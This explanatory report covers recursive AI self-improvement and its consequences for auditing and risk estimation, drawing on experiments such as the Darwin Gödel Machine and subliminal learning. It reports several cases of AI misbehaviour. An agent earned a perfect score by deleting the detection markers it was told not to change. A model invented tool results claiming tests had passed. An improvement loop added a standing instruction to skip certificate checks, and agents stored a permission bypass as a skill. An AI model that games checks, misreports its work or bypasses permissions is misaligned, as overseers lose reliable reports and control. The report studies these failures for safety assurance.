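# Recursive self-improvement in AI, and why it would break traditional audit and risk models

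## What recursive self-improvement is, and what audits and risk models are for

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement makes them better at producing further improvements. For example, a model might write faster training code, which yields a better model for the same money, and that model then writes even better training code. The idea was theoretical for half a century. As of late 2026, the largest AI companies discuss it in public reports, and some are pursuing it.

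Auditors examine evidence, often once a year, to judge whether a computer system does what its owner claims. Risk analysts estimate how likely a failure is and how much damage it would cause. Both professions developed their methods for systems that people change deliberately and at intervals, and RSI could mean that systems no longer change this way.

### Telling RSI from its neighbours

In each improvement cycle of RSI, someone or something proposes a change to an AI system, and an evaluator, which may be a set of tests, another model or a group of people, scores the result. If the score is good enough, the change passes into the next version. The process is recursive because of how one cycle affects the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test of this, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about.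 Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), requires gains from one cycle to contribute to the ability to make more.

A model that revises a single answer fails this test. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft a letter, criticise the draft and rewrite it. The letter may get better, but the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what it does) don't change, so the next user starts from the same place. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that such refinements vanish when the episode ends. The refinements are also unreliable, because without some outside check, such as running the code, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse.

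Learning from new data comes closer to recursive self-improvement. A spam filter that retrains every night on the messages its users flagged will change over the course of a week. But the engineers' training procedure stays the same, and getting better at filtering spam doesn't make the filter better at training spam filters.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is harder to classify because it made its own training data by playing against itself. Its design stayed fixed, but each stronger network guided the search that produced the next batch of games. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as recursive improvement through data, whereas the *Survey* treats repeated updates under a fixed rule as ordinary learning. AlphaZero probably did have a recursive loop, but it was narrow, because its gains helped it improve further at board games and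 gave it no ability to build AI.

AI that helps human developers is the hardest related case to distinguish from RSI, because it can gradually become RSI. A good assistant helps a programmer finish a task sooner, but whether AI research and development (AI R&D) as a whole goes faster depends on the rest of the process. An experiment may still wait weeks for scarce computing time, for example. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that evidence of AI assisting research does not establish that better AI keeps strengthening the assistance, let alone that the process could sustain itself.

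*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes the same objection with a comparison to biology. Biologists have spent seventy years trying to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry and have made substantial progress on specific components. Likewise, improving parts of an AI system under human direction would be "a radically different achievement" from starting a process that runs on its own. That distinction between the parts and the whole seems right, but it is a weaker reason for calm, because improvements can compound even in a loop that still needs people.

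### Weak, strong and autonomous

In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI but writes here in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. A technology is weakly recursive if it is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. A strongly recursive technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as Ball knows has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion inside AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

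Other writers use "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises a scale that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. On that scale, weak RSI improves a system's performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the ability to improve. Chen and colleagues focus on the evaluator, contrasting "bounded self-refinement", which works towards a fixed external standard, with open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement.

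These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose people at a laboratory approve every change, but each model greatly improves the research methods used to build the next. Ball would call that weak, while Yampolskiy's scale would put it near strong. An unsupervised agent that rewrites its own prompts overnight to raise its score on a fixed test needs no human direction, yet it is weak on Yampolskiy's scale and bounded on Chen and colleagues'. Anyone who has to vouch for such systems needs to know both who decides on a change and whether the standard for judging it stays the same. The term "autonomous RSI" fits Ball's strong form, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human direction. Plain "RSI" also covers loops in which people still take part.

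AI companies don't agree on what "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) means. Some count any AI feedback into the next model and others count only full autonomy, the Associated Press found in a report that Mint ran in September 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the phrases "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI" without defining either. Willison (2026), a software developer who comments on AI tools, noticed that the post never expands the acronym. If RSI can be "full", it can presumably also be partial. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, explicitly treat it as a matter of degree. They think weak loops are "arguably already at play", and their examples include automated searches for better network designs and AI assistance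 in designing chips.

So one company may say "yes" and another "not yet" about the same working practices. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that had this problem at an event held in October 2026 by FAR.AI, a safety non-profit. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with RSI, and soon found that it had to settle what RSI was. One question is whether it counts as RSI if people are still needed for some steps, which in Conitzer's view already seems to describe the present. Another is whether it counts if the AI does all the work and people only supply hardware and approve proposals. In that case, he fears that people could lose track of what they were approving and let the process run because the AI argued that it was safe.

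No laboratory claims to have achieved autonomous RSI. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet", OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, and Elon Musk said in March 2026 that xAI's process was not yet fully automated. But several laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, say that AI already speeds up their research.

### What the "self" is

Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the output of the process feeds back into the process. They say they don't mean a single program that rewrites its own code, although the word suggests one, and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a distributed loop run jointly by AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, in which no single member has to modify itself.

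For example, a company's model could write a new data-filtering program, which engineers would approve. A cluster of machines would train a new model on the filtered data, and that model would work on the next filter. The old model's weights would never change, and the company might delete them, but the company would have become better at producing models.

The part that changes can also be much smaller than a model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports that people who build software agents now apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to loops in which the model stays frozen and only its scaffold improves. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and control code. An examiner who compared the model's weights in January and December would find them identical and could miss every important change to the scaffold.

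### From proof to testing

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The ability to design better machines almost follows from the definition, but an explosion also requires that each improvement not be so much harder than the last that progress stalls, which the definition does not guarantee.

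Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea its modern form, under the name "seed AI", in work from 2001 and 2007 that Zhang and colleagues cite. A seed AI need not start out superhuman, but its self-improvement must increase its ability to improve itself, not only its performance at some task.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is the strictest version of recursive self-improvement. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving, from axioms describing itself and its surroundings, that making the change now serves its goal better than continuing to search. Genewein and colleagues point out that the design requires complete self-knowledge, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what the machine can prove, so it may never be able to show that a beneficial rewrite is beneficial.

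Working systems have dropped the proof requirement. Zhang and colleagues find that practical successors, some of which keep Gödel's name, accept a change when it scores well enough on tests or statistical estimates. A valid proof would cover whatever the axioms covered, including situations nobody had tried. A test score is evidence about the tasks in the test, so someone has to judge how far it applies to other tasks, which is the kind of judgment auditors make.

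### What an audit establishes

Suppose a company pays 800 employees through a payroll program and hires an outside firm to audit it once a year. The managers claim that nobody can change a pay rate without a second person's approval. They want the auditor to provide assurance, which is an independent party's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether a claim meets stated criteria.

The criteria come first, and they must be specific enough to check, such as "a manager other than the requester approves every change of pay rate before the next payment run" rather than "payroll is well run". The approval rule is a control, a procedure or mechanism meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. Evidence means the system's logs, the approval records and whatever else the auditor can see or repeat directly; a manager's word is weaker evidence. Independence means that the auditor neither runs the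 payroll nor answers to the people who do, and so has no stake in a clean result.

The auditor then tests the control's design and its operating effectiveness. The design is sound if the control would stop a clerk from raising his own pay when everyone follows it, and the auditor may be able to settle this by reading the rule and walking through one case. Operating effectiveness means that the control worked as designed throughout the period audited, so the auditor checks whether people followed it in March, in July and in November. If a manager switched off the approval step for two weeks in August to clear a backlog, the control failed even though its design was sound.

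Auditors don't check every change. Suppose there were 600 in the year and the auditor picks 25 at random. If people had skipped the approval one time in ten, the chance that the sample would contain no skipped approvals is about 0.9 to the power of 25, or 7%. A clean sample is therefore fair evidence that the true failure rate was below one in ten. This evidence covers the whole year because the auditor sampled from the whole year. It doesn't directly cover the following January, so anyone who relies on the report then is assuming that the payroll department carries on as before.

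### What a risk estimate multiplies

A risk analyst studying the same company estimates what a dishonest change of pay might cost. In the simplest model, risk is likelihood times impact. If such a fraud would happen about once in five years without controls, and would cost $50,000, the expected loss is 0.2 × $50,000, or $10,000 a year. Practitioners call this the inherent risk. If the approval step stops nine attempts in ten, the remaining $1,000 a year is the residual risk, which the company can compare with the price of insurance or of a further control.

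The arithmetic is trivial, but the inputs depend on assumptions. "Once in five years" and "nine in ten" come from records of what happened at this company or at others like it. Using them for next year assumes stationarity, which means that the process producing the events does not change between the data and the forecast. The $50,000 figure also assumes, less obviously, that the program will not gain new abilities on its own. Payroll software can pay the wrong amount to the wrong person, but it won't acquire a new way of losing money between paydays unless somebody changes the software.

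Payroll software changes when tax tables are revised each year and when the vendor ships updates. Auditors can handle this because each change leaves a record of who requested it, who tested it, and which manager approved it before it went live. If the records show that nobody has changed the overtime calculation since it was last tested, auditors can rely on that test for every payday in the year. Which of these parts, from the criteria and the sample to the "once in five years", needs a system that stays the same, or that changes only when people decide it should?

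## How an AI system changes itself, and how a flaw is passed on

A self-improving AI system changes itself in steps much like those of a payroll update, but software may carry out every step, and some of the changes leave nothing a person can read.

The improvement cycle has four steps: propose, evaluate, select and inherit. For example, an agent that fixes bugs in other people's software might find from its logs that it often fails because its only editing tool overwrites whole files. It proposes a tool that replaces a single passage and writes the code for it. An evaluator runs the changed agent on sixty bugs with known fixes and counts how many it gets right. A selection rule compares that count with those of earlier versions and keeps or drops the change. If the change is kept, the next version inherits the new tool and can use it to edit its own code, which makes the cycle recursive.

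In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a separate stage before the proposal to diagnose what the current version does badly. They also stress that a system can apply the cycle to the improvement procedure itself. For example, the bug-fixing agent might rewrite its instructions for reading its logs, and every later diagnosis would then start from the new instructions.

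Chen and colleagues (2026) classify these systems by what they improve and who checks the improvement. A person may review each change, the system may score itself while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy, or nobody may review anything. Nearly all the work they surveyed combines automatic scoring with human auditing. They found few fully closed loops, and they consider the most consequential to be those that also rewrite their own definition of "better". Their survey covers only published research, so practice inside the largest laboratories may differ. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) also consider how long a change lasts.

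### What can change, and what record the change leaves

| Part | What the edit alters | Record it leaves | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory, control code | A line-by-line difference between old and new files | Yes |
| Weights | Up to billions of numbers, through training | Two files of numbers and a training log | No |
| Training data | Examples added, dropped or written by a model | The dataset | Each example, but not always what the whole set teaches |
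| Training code and chips | Programs that run the training; circuit designs | A difference in code or in the circuit description | Yes, though the reason it works may be obscure |
| Architecture | The layout of the network | A difference in code, and new weights | The code, but not the weights |
| Evaluator | Tests, scoring code, pass marks or a judge model | A difference in code, or new weights | Only where it is code |

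Changes to the scaffold are the easiest to follow. Ordinary version-control software shows which lines an edit removed and added, so a reviewer who knows the program can see within minutes what changed. Working out what the change will do takes longer. Memory needs particular attention, because an agent can store a note or a reusable skill during ordinary work without anyone thinking of it as an update.

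Weights are at the other extreme. Training changes a great many numbers by small amounts. Engineers can subtract the old file from the new one to get an exact list of every change, but nobody can tell from that list that the model now refuses fewer dangerous requests. They have to test the new model's behaviour to find that out.

Chen and colleagues count training on a model's own output among the main routes to self-improvement, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already curate or create better data for their successors. A person can read any single training example, but there are too many to read them all, and an experiment described below shows that even a full reading could miss what a model would learn from the data.

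The training programs and the circuits they run on also leave a readable record, but engineers can undo a change to the programs more easily. Restoring last week's code may take minutes, whereas a circuit stays in every manufactured chip until the owner replaces the chip.

A few lines of code may change a model's architecture by adding a layer or changing how two layers connect. The old weights usually do not fit the new layout, so the developers have to train again, and test results for the old model become weak evidence about the new one.

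Changes to the evaluator can be smaller still. Lowering a pass mark from 40% to 30% changes one character but lets lower scores pass. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what is measured. If the evaluator is itself a model, revising it produces new weights, which are hard to interpret.

Gong and colleagues would add the environment the system runs in. The sandbox and permissions set hard limits on what an agent can do, so a loop that could alter them could remove those limits. Some designs change several parts at once. *HELIX* (2026) evolves the model and the scaffold together, but restricts each step to a bounded change that people can inspect.

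### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest published example of the full cycle. The system tests each rewrite, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof.

It begins with a single coding agent made up of a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but gives every agent some chance of being picked. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, chooses one feature to add, and adds it to a copy of its code. The program then tests this offspring on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On one benchmark, the strongest candidates go on to 200 tasks. The program discards offspring that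 don't run or can no longer edit code. It adds the others to the archive, even if they score worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to guide selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole set. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the smaller gain on the whole set is probably due in part to selection. The top scorer among dozens of agents was usually partly lucky on the particular tasks used to choose it. An auditor who saw only the 50-task result would overstate the gain by nearly half.

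The improvement was still real, since the best agent's new code also raised the score of a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The changes included finer editing tools and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. Two control experiments tested which parts of the loop mattered. When the starting agent wrote all the modifications, progress tapered off early. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one bad edit made later progress harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. The search therefore benefits from keeping imperfect versions, but this also means that a version with an unnoticed flaw can keep producing descendants.

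The weights and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed throughout the experiment. One run took about two weeks. Agents ran in sandboxes with time limits, and the researchers monitored the changes, but nobody had to approve a modification before it took effect. The archive still recorded each agent's parent and the code differences between them, which makes this one of the easiest kinds of self-modifying system for an auditor to reconstruct.

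### A perfect score from a disabled check

An appendix to the same paper describes how readable records can still mislead. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. For example, it would report that all the tests had passed when no test had run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of removing this fault.

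The agent's software wrote special markers into the record whenever a real tool ran, so that imitated tool calls could be detected automatically. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent's score was its average over three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding imitated calls and, if it had avoided them, up to one more for using real tools.

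In 150 rounds, the search produced two promising agents. Node 96 scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the output. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The fault remained, but the check found no imitations because there were no markers left to imitate.

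Anyone could have read the edit, but a busy reviewer might have taken it for tidying up, because the comment beside the new code was "Use structured format instead of text markers". To see the problem, the reviewer had to know that a function elsewhere searched for those markers. The researchers had hidden that function from the agent. They report that this kind of score-gaming happens more often when the agent can see the checking functions.

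A rule that selects the highest-scoring agent would choose one that had broken the check, whether on purpose or by accident, over node 96, which had partly solved the problem. The researchers caught node 114 because they looked at how it had earned its score.

### AlphaEvolve and a test with a right answer

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is narrower than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it works on infrastructure that a large company uses. Gemini language models write candidate programs, automated evaluators run and score them, and an evolutionary rule chooses which programs go into the prompts for the next round.

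One task was to divide a large matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a way to do this that made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving was small because, judging from these figures, the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Google DeepMind also reports a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and says that optimising such routines now takes days of automated experiments rather than weeks of expert work.

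These are the company's own figures. The loop is recursive because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models and speeds up the training of Gemini models. But a 1% saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train without necessarily making it better at finding further savings. The published results don't measure that second effect.

AlphaEvolve's changes are comparatively easy to check. A matrix multiplication has a right answer, so the evaluator can confirm that a faster routine still gives it. The scheduling rule is human-readable code. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the altered circuit had to pass verification that it still worked correctly. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), by May 2026 the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of those chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist,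 described one of its circuits, now part of the silicon, as "so counterintuitive yet efficient". An engineer who can read such a design but can't see why it works has to rely on verification.

### What the successors add

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most important successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine for this report because it makes the improvement procedure editable. In the earlier system, the agents could not alter the handwritten routine that turned test logs into an instruction about what to improve. *Hyperagents* moved that job into the program that the agents rewrite.

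The new system did about as well at coding as the old one, and it also worked on other tasks. Its score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on unseen papers, and its score for designing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The zero is misleading because the starting agent only failed to give its answers in the required format. When the improvement procedure was frozen, the scores reached only 0.0 and 0.213. When people adapted the procedure by hand to each subject, the scores reached 0.590 and 0.348. Five runs were too few to establish that *Hyperagents* was better than the hand-adapted procedure, but it at least matched human engineers at designing an improvement procedure for these tasks.

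Some of what the system learned carried over to another subject. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used them to produce graders for olympiad mathematics. The evolved agents produced much better graders than the starting agent, which had almost no ability to produce them. They had given themselves persistent memory and a way of tracking performance, which help with almost any improvement task. The researchers used frozen models, fixed tests and, in the main experiments, a fixed rule for choosing parent agents, and they do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

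*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changed the selection step. It judges an agent by all its descendants, on the theory that a mediocre agent may produce excellent ones. The survey also covers Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. The version an auditor records at the start of a task may therefore differ from the one that finishes it.

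Reported scores have risen as well. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, and 78.3% for the later Mendel Gödel Machine. The two systems use different language models, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to better self-improvement.

Darzi and colleagues' own experiment is more modest and better controlled. They trained a simple formula to predict whether a proposed edit was worth trying, based on its text and its parent's score. They used one group of tasks to steer the search and another to report the result, so selection did not inflate the reported score. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the chosen agent solved 87.0% of the unseen tasks in one coding benchmark, against 81.2% for the unmodified scaffold. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it solved 86.6%, almost the same as the 86.5%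 from their version of the Huxley-Gödel selection rule. Some loops build such a separation into the selection step. AIDE², another system that Darzi and colleagues cite, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a coding agent whose cycle ends with independent verification.

### How a flaw gets through selection

Gong and colleagues illustrate inheritance with two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission. One uses it once and keeps no trace of it. The other stores the trick as a reusable skill after getting a high score, because the scoring rewards finishing the task and doesn't account for permissions. Later jobs use the skill without the context in which it arose, and a model trained on those jobs may learn the shortcut too.

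Roesner and Kohno tested something close to this in 2026, in an experiment that Pu and colleagues describe. They planted tasks involving websites with self-signed certificates in a benchmark for *Hyperagents*. A certificate lets a program confirm that it has reached the right website. No outside party vouches for a self-signed one, so a securely written program refuses the connection. The part of the system that writes improvements then added a standing instruction to skip the check. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had not seen before. They still did so after further evolution on a clean benchmark, presumably because nothing in that benchmark penalised the instruction.

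That is direct evidence of a flaw passing from version to version in a self-improving system. The instruction was at least in plain text, so someone who searched the scaffold for it could have deleted it.

### Traits that travel in clean data

Developers often train one model on another's output, a process called distillation, and filter out bad examples first. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this filtering stops a "teacher" model's traits from reaching the "student".

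Researchers prompted a model, the teacher, to favour owls and had it generate only sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, then trained a student, the original model without the prompt, on the rest. The student showed a much stronger preference for owls, although the sequences contained no reference to animals. The experiment also worked with other animals and with trees. In tests with GPT-4.1, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite.

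Teachers passed on more serious traits in the same way. The researchers used a misaligned teacher, meaning one that tended to give harmful answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its data. Its student still gave harmful answers. The same thing happened when they used the teacher's written reasoning on mathematics problems and kept only correct, harmless-looking examples. They could not find the trait in the data by reading examples themselves or by asking language models to classify them.

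The effect depends on whether the models are related. Data from GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one built on Qwen2.5, another company's model. The signal therefore seems to consist of statistical patterns specific to one base model, with no meaning a reader could find.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. In the case of squared error, suppose the student has weights w and the teacher, which began from the same weights, has w + d, where d is small. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about Jd, where the matrix J gives how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by cJᵀJd, where c is positive. The overlap between that change and d is c|Jd|², which cannot be negative. So whatever the inputs are about, imitating the teacher's outputs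 never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that began from different weights, because its J is different.

A self-improving system will often meet the condition that teacher and student share a base model. If a company builds versions 5 and 6 by further training of the same base model, and version 5 writes data for version 6, a trait could pass between them unnoticed. Training a new base model from scratch should mostly prevent this, though openly bad examples could still get into the data. The experiments used simple traits and passed them from teacher to student only once, so they don't show that a trait would strengthen over many versions. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, concludes that safety evaluations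 may need to examine where models and training data came from, as well as how the models behave. An auditor could therefore ask for a record of which model wrote which data.

### An evaluator with the same blind spots

Suppose a model misses one in ten of the security holes in the code it writes. A second, unrelated model checks the code and also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one hole in a hundred gets past both. If the checker is a copy of the writer, it may miss exactly the same holes, in which case the second check adds nothing and one in ten still gets through.

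Gong and colleagues argue that repetition could make this worse. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it previously approved, the flaws it missed become examples of good work, and the revised evaluator may be even less likely to object to them. This mechanism is plausible, but they infer it from known biases in AI judges and from systems that learn from their own ratings, not from a measured trend.

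Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the evaluator is more reliable. It works best in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which the score used to decide which changes to accept rose even as correctness by an outside measure fell.

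### Fifty versions, with and without repair

A risk that looks acceptable for one release can make failure likely over a long series of releases. Suppose a system has some safety property, such as always checking certificates, and each new version keeps it with probability 0.99. If nothing repairs a loss, the property survives 50 versions with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61, and 200 versions with probability of about 0.13.

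People also find and fix flaws, which this calculation leaves out. Suppose flaws still enter at 1% per version, but each flawed version has a 10% chance of repair before the next. If x is the share of versions with the flaw, the share in the next version is 0.01(1 − x) + 0.9x. In the long run, new flaws balance repairs, so 0.01(1 − x) = 0.1x, and x = 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. Without repair, the share climbs towards 100%.

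The long-run share of versions with the flaw depends only on the ratio between the rate at which flaws enter and the rate at which they are repaired. Halving the first or doubling the second brings the share down to about 5%. If repair falls to 1% per version, half of all versions have the flaw. Self-improving systems therefore don't have to decay over time. Whether they do depends on how quickly someone or something detects and repairs the damage.

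Both rates may change as the system does. A more capable system might find more of its own flaws, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest using the loop to improve safety. But some flaws disable their own detection, as node 114's did. If one flaw in ten is of this kind, such flaws enter at 0.1% per version and nothing removes them. The chance that the system has at least one is then about 5% after 50 versions and 39% after 500, however well other flaws are repaired.

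Reliable estimates of these rates are hard to find. A survey that Pu and colleagues discuss found only limited evidence of repair across successive systems, and they observe that studies of editable improvement procedures measure gains in ability more directly than whether safeguards survive. The repair rate also depends on how quickly new versions arrive, because it is counted per version while people work in weeks and months. Suppose reviewers repair 10% per version at the present pace. If versions then arrive ten times as fast and the reviewers work no faster, repair drops to about 1% per version. With flaws still entering at 1%, the long-run share of flawed versions rises from 9% to about half.

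## What makes the loop accelerate, and how far it has closed

How quickly new versions of an AI system arrive depends on how much AI speeds up research and how much harder research gets as the easy ideas run out. These effects can offset each other, so AI can help with AI research for years without setting off runaway improvement.

### A growth model and its threshold

Economists describe this balance with a short equation. If A is the capability of AI systems and S is the research effort that goes into improving them, capability grows at the rate

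dA/dt = S^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the growth rate that the same researchers can sustain falls by about a quarter each time capability doubles.

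If AI supplies the effort, so that S is proportional to A, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with capability only if λ exceeds β.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine. Infinitely many doublings would then take 7.7 years in total, at which point A would be infinite. No real system can reach that point, so the equation must stop holding before then.

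With the values swapped, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes about three and a half years. The loop slows down, but the AI still makes a large difference. If research effort stayed fixed, each doubling would take 1.5 times as long as the last, and the tenth would take about 42 years.

### The recursive reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reduces the balance to a single "recursive reproduction number", which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, a small gain in capability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, and below 1 the effect dies away. In the simple model above, the number is λ divided by β, so the two examples give 1.5 and 0.67.

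Burtsev's general formula is χa/σ. Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress, and χ is the fraction of the possible benefit that gets through testing, integration and deployment into the next system. If AI agents propose twice as many good changes as engineers have time to test, χ is at most a half. A company could therefore raise χa/σ above 1 without a more capable model, by letting more of the AI's output through to the next system.

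The formula also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. In Burtsev's basic model, more money and more chips speed up research but don't change the reproduction number. A loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary growth. A risk analyst therefore can't use the slope of a laboratory's test scores to tell whether the laboratory has passed 1.

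Each cycle also takes time. If the number is 1.5 and a gain takes six months to produce a better research tool, the gain can grow at most 1.5 times per cycle, or 2.25 times a year, however much the laboratory spends. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the cycle time rapidly approaches zero. That rules out the 7.7-year result for any laboratory whose training runs have a minimum length, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

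Burtsev expects any single research approach to run out eventually, which would bring the number back below 1, but a good deal could happen first. In an illustrative run without feedback, AI reaches broad human-like competence after 24 years and far surpasses it after 96. Feedback too weak to pass the threshold brings these milestones forward by about 3 and 22 years, respectively. The strongest feedback Burtsev tries shrinks the gap between the milestones from 72 years to less than six months. Nobody has measured the main quantities, and Burtsev picked values that would show different kinds of behaviour, so these results are not forecasts.

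An extension of the model covers several laboratories. Suppose each unit of improvement at one laboratory produces 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at a rival that copies or buys the result, and vice versa. Neither laboratory passes the threshold alone, but together they do, because each unit leads to 1.1 units across the two. An auditor who examined only one laboratory would not see that the threshold had been passed.

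### Putting numbers to the threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate whether the loop has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up with no added researchers or computing power. They start from the same equation, which the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe innovation in general, but separate a model's capability from algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.

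Their condition is that the loop accelerates unaided if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. The return to research corresponds to λ/β, and the simple model is the special case in which the other two quantities both equal 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from dozens of tests. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so it has taken a tripling of effort to keep efficiency tripling. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points alone would have to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

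The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was not clearly above zero. At that rate, a gain of seven points would not quite double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to accelerate on its own but seems to be getting stronger.

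The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But the fourfold productivity gain is probably an overestimate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts it nearer 1.6-fold in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* That would mean a return of 3% per point, below both thresholds.

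Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

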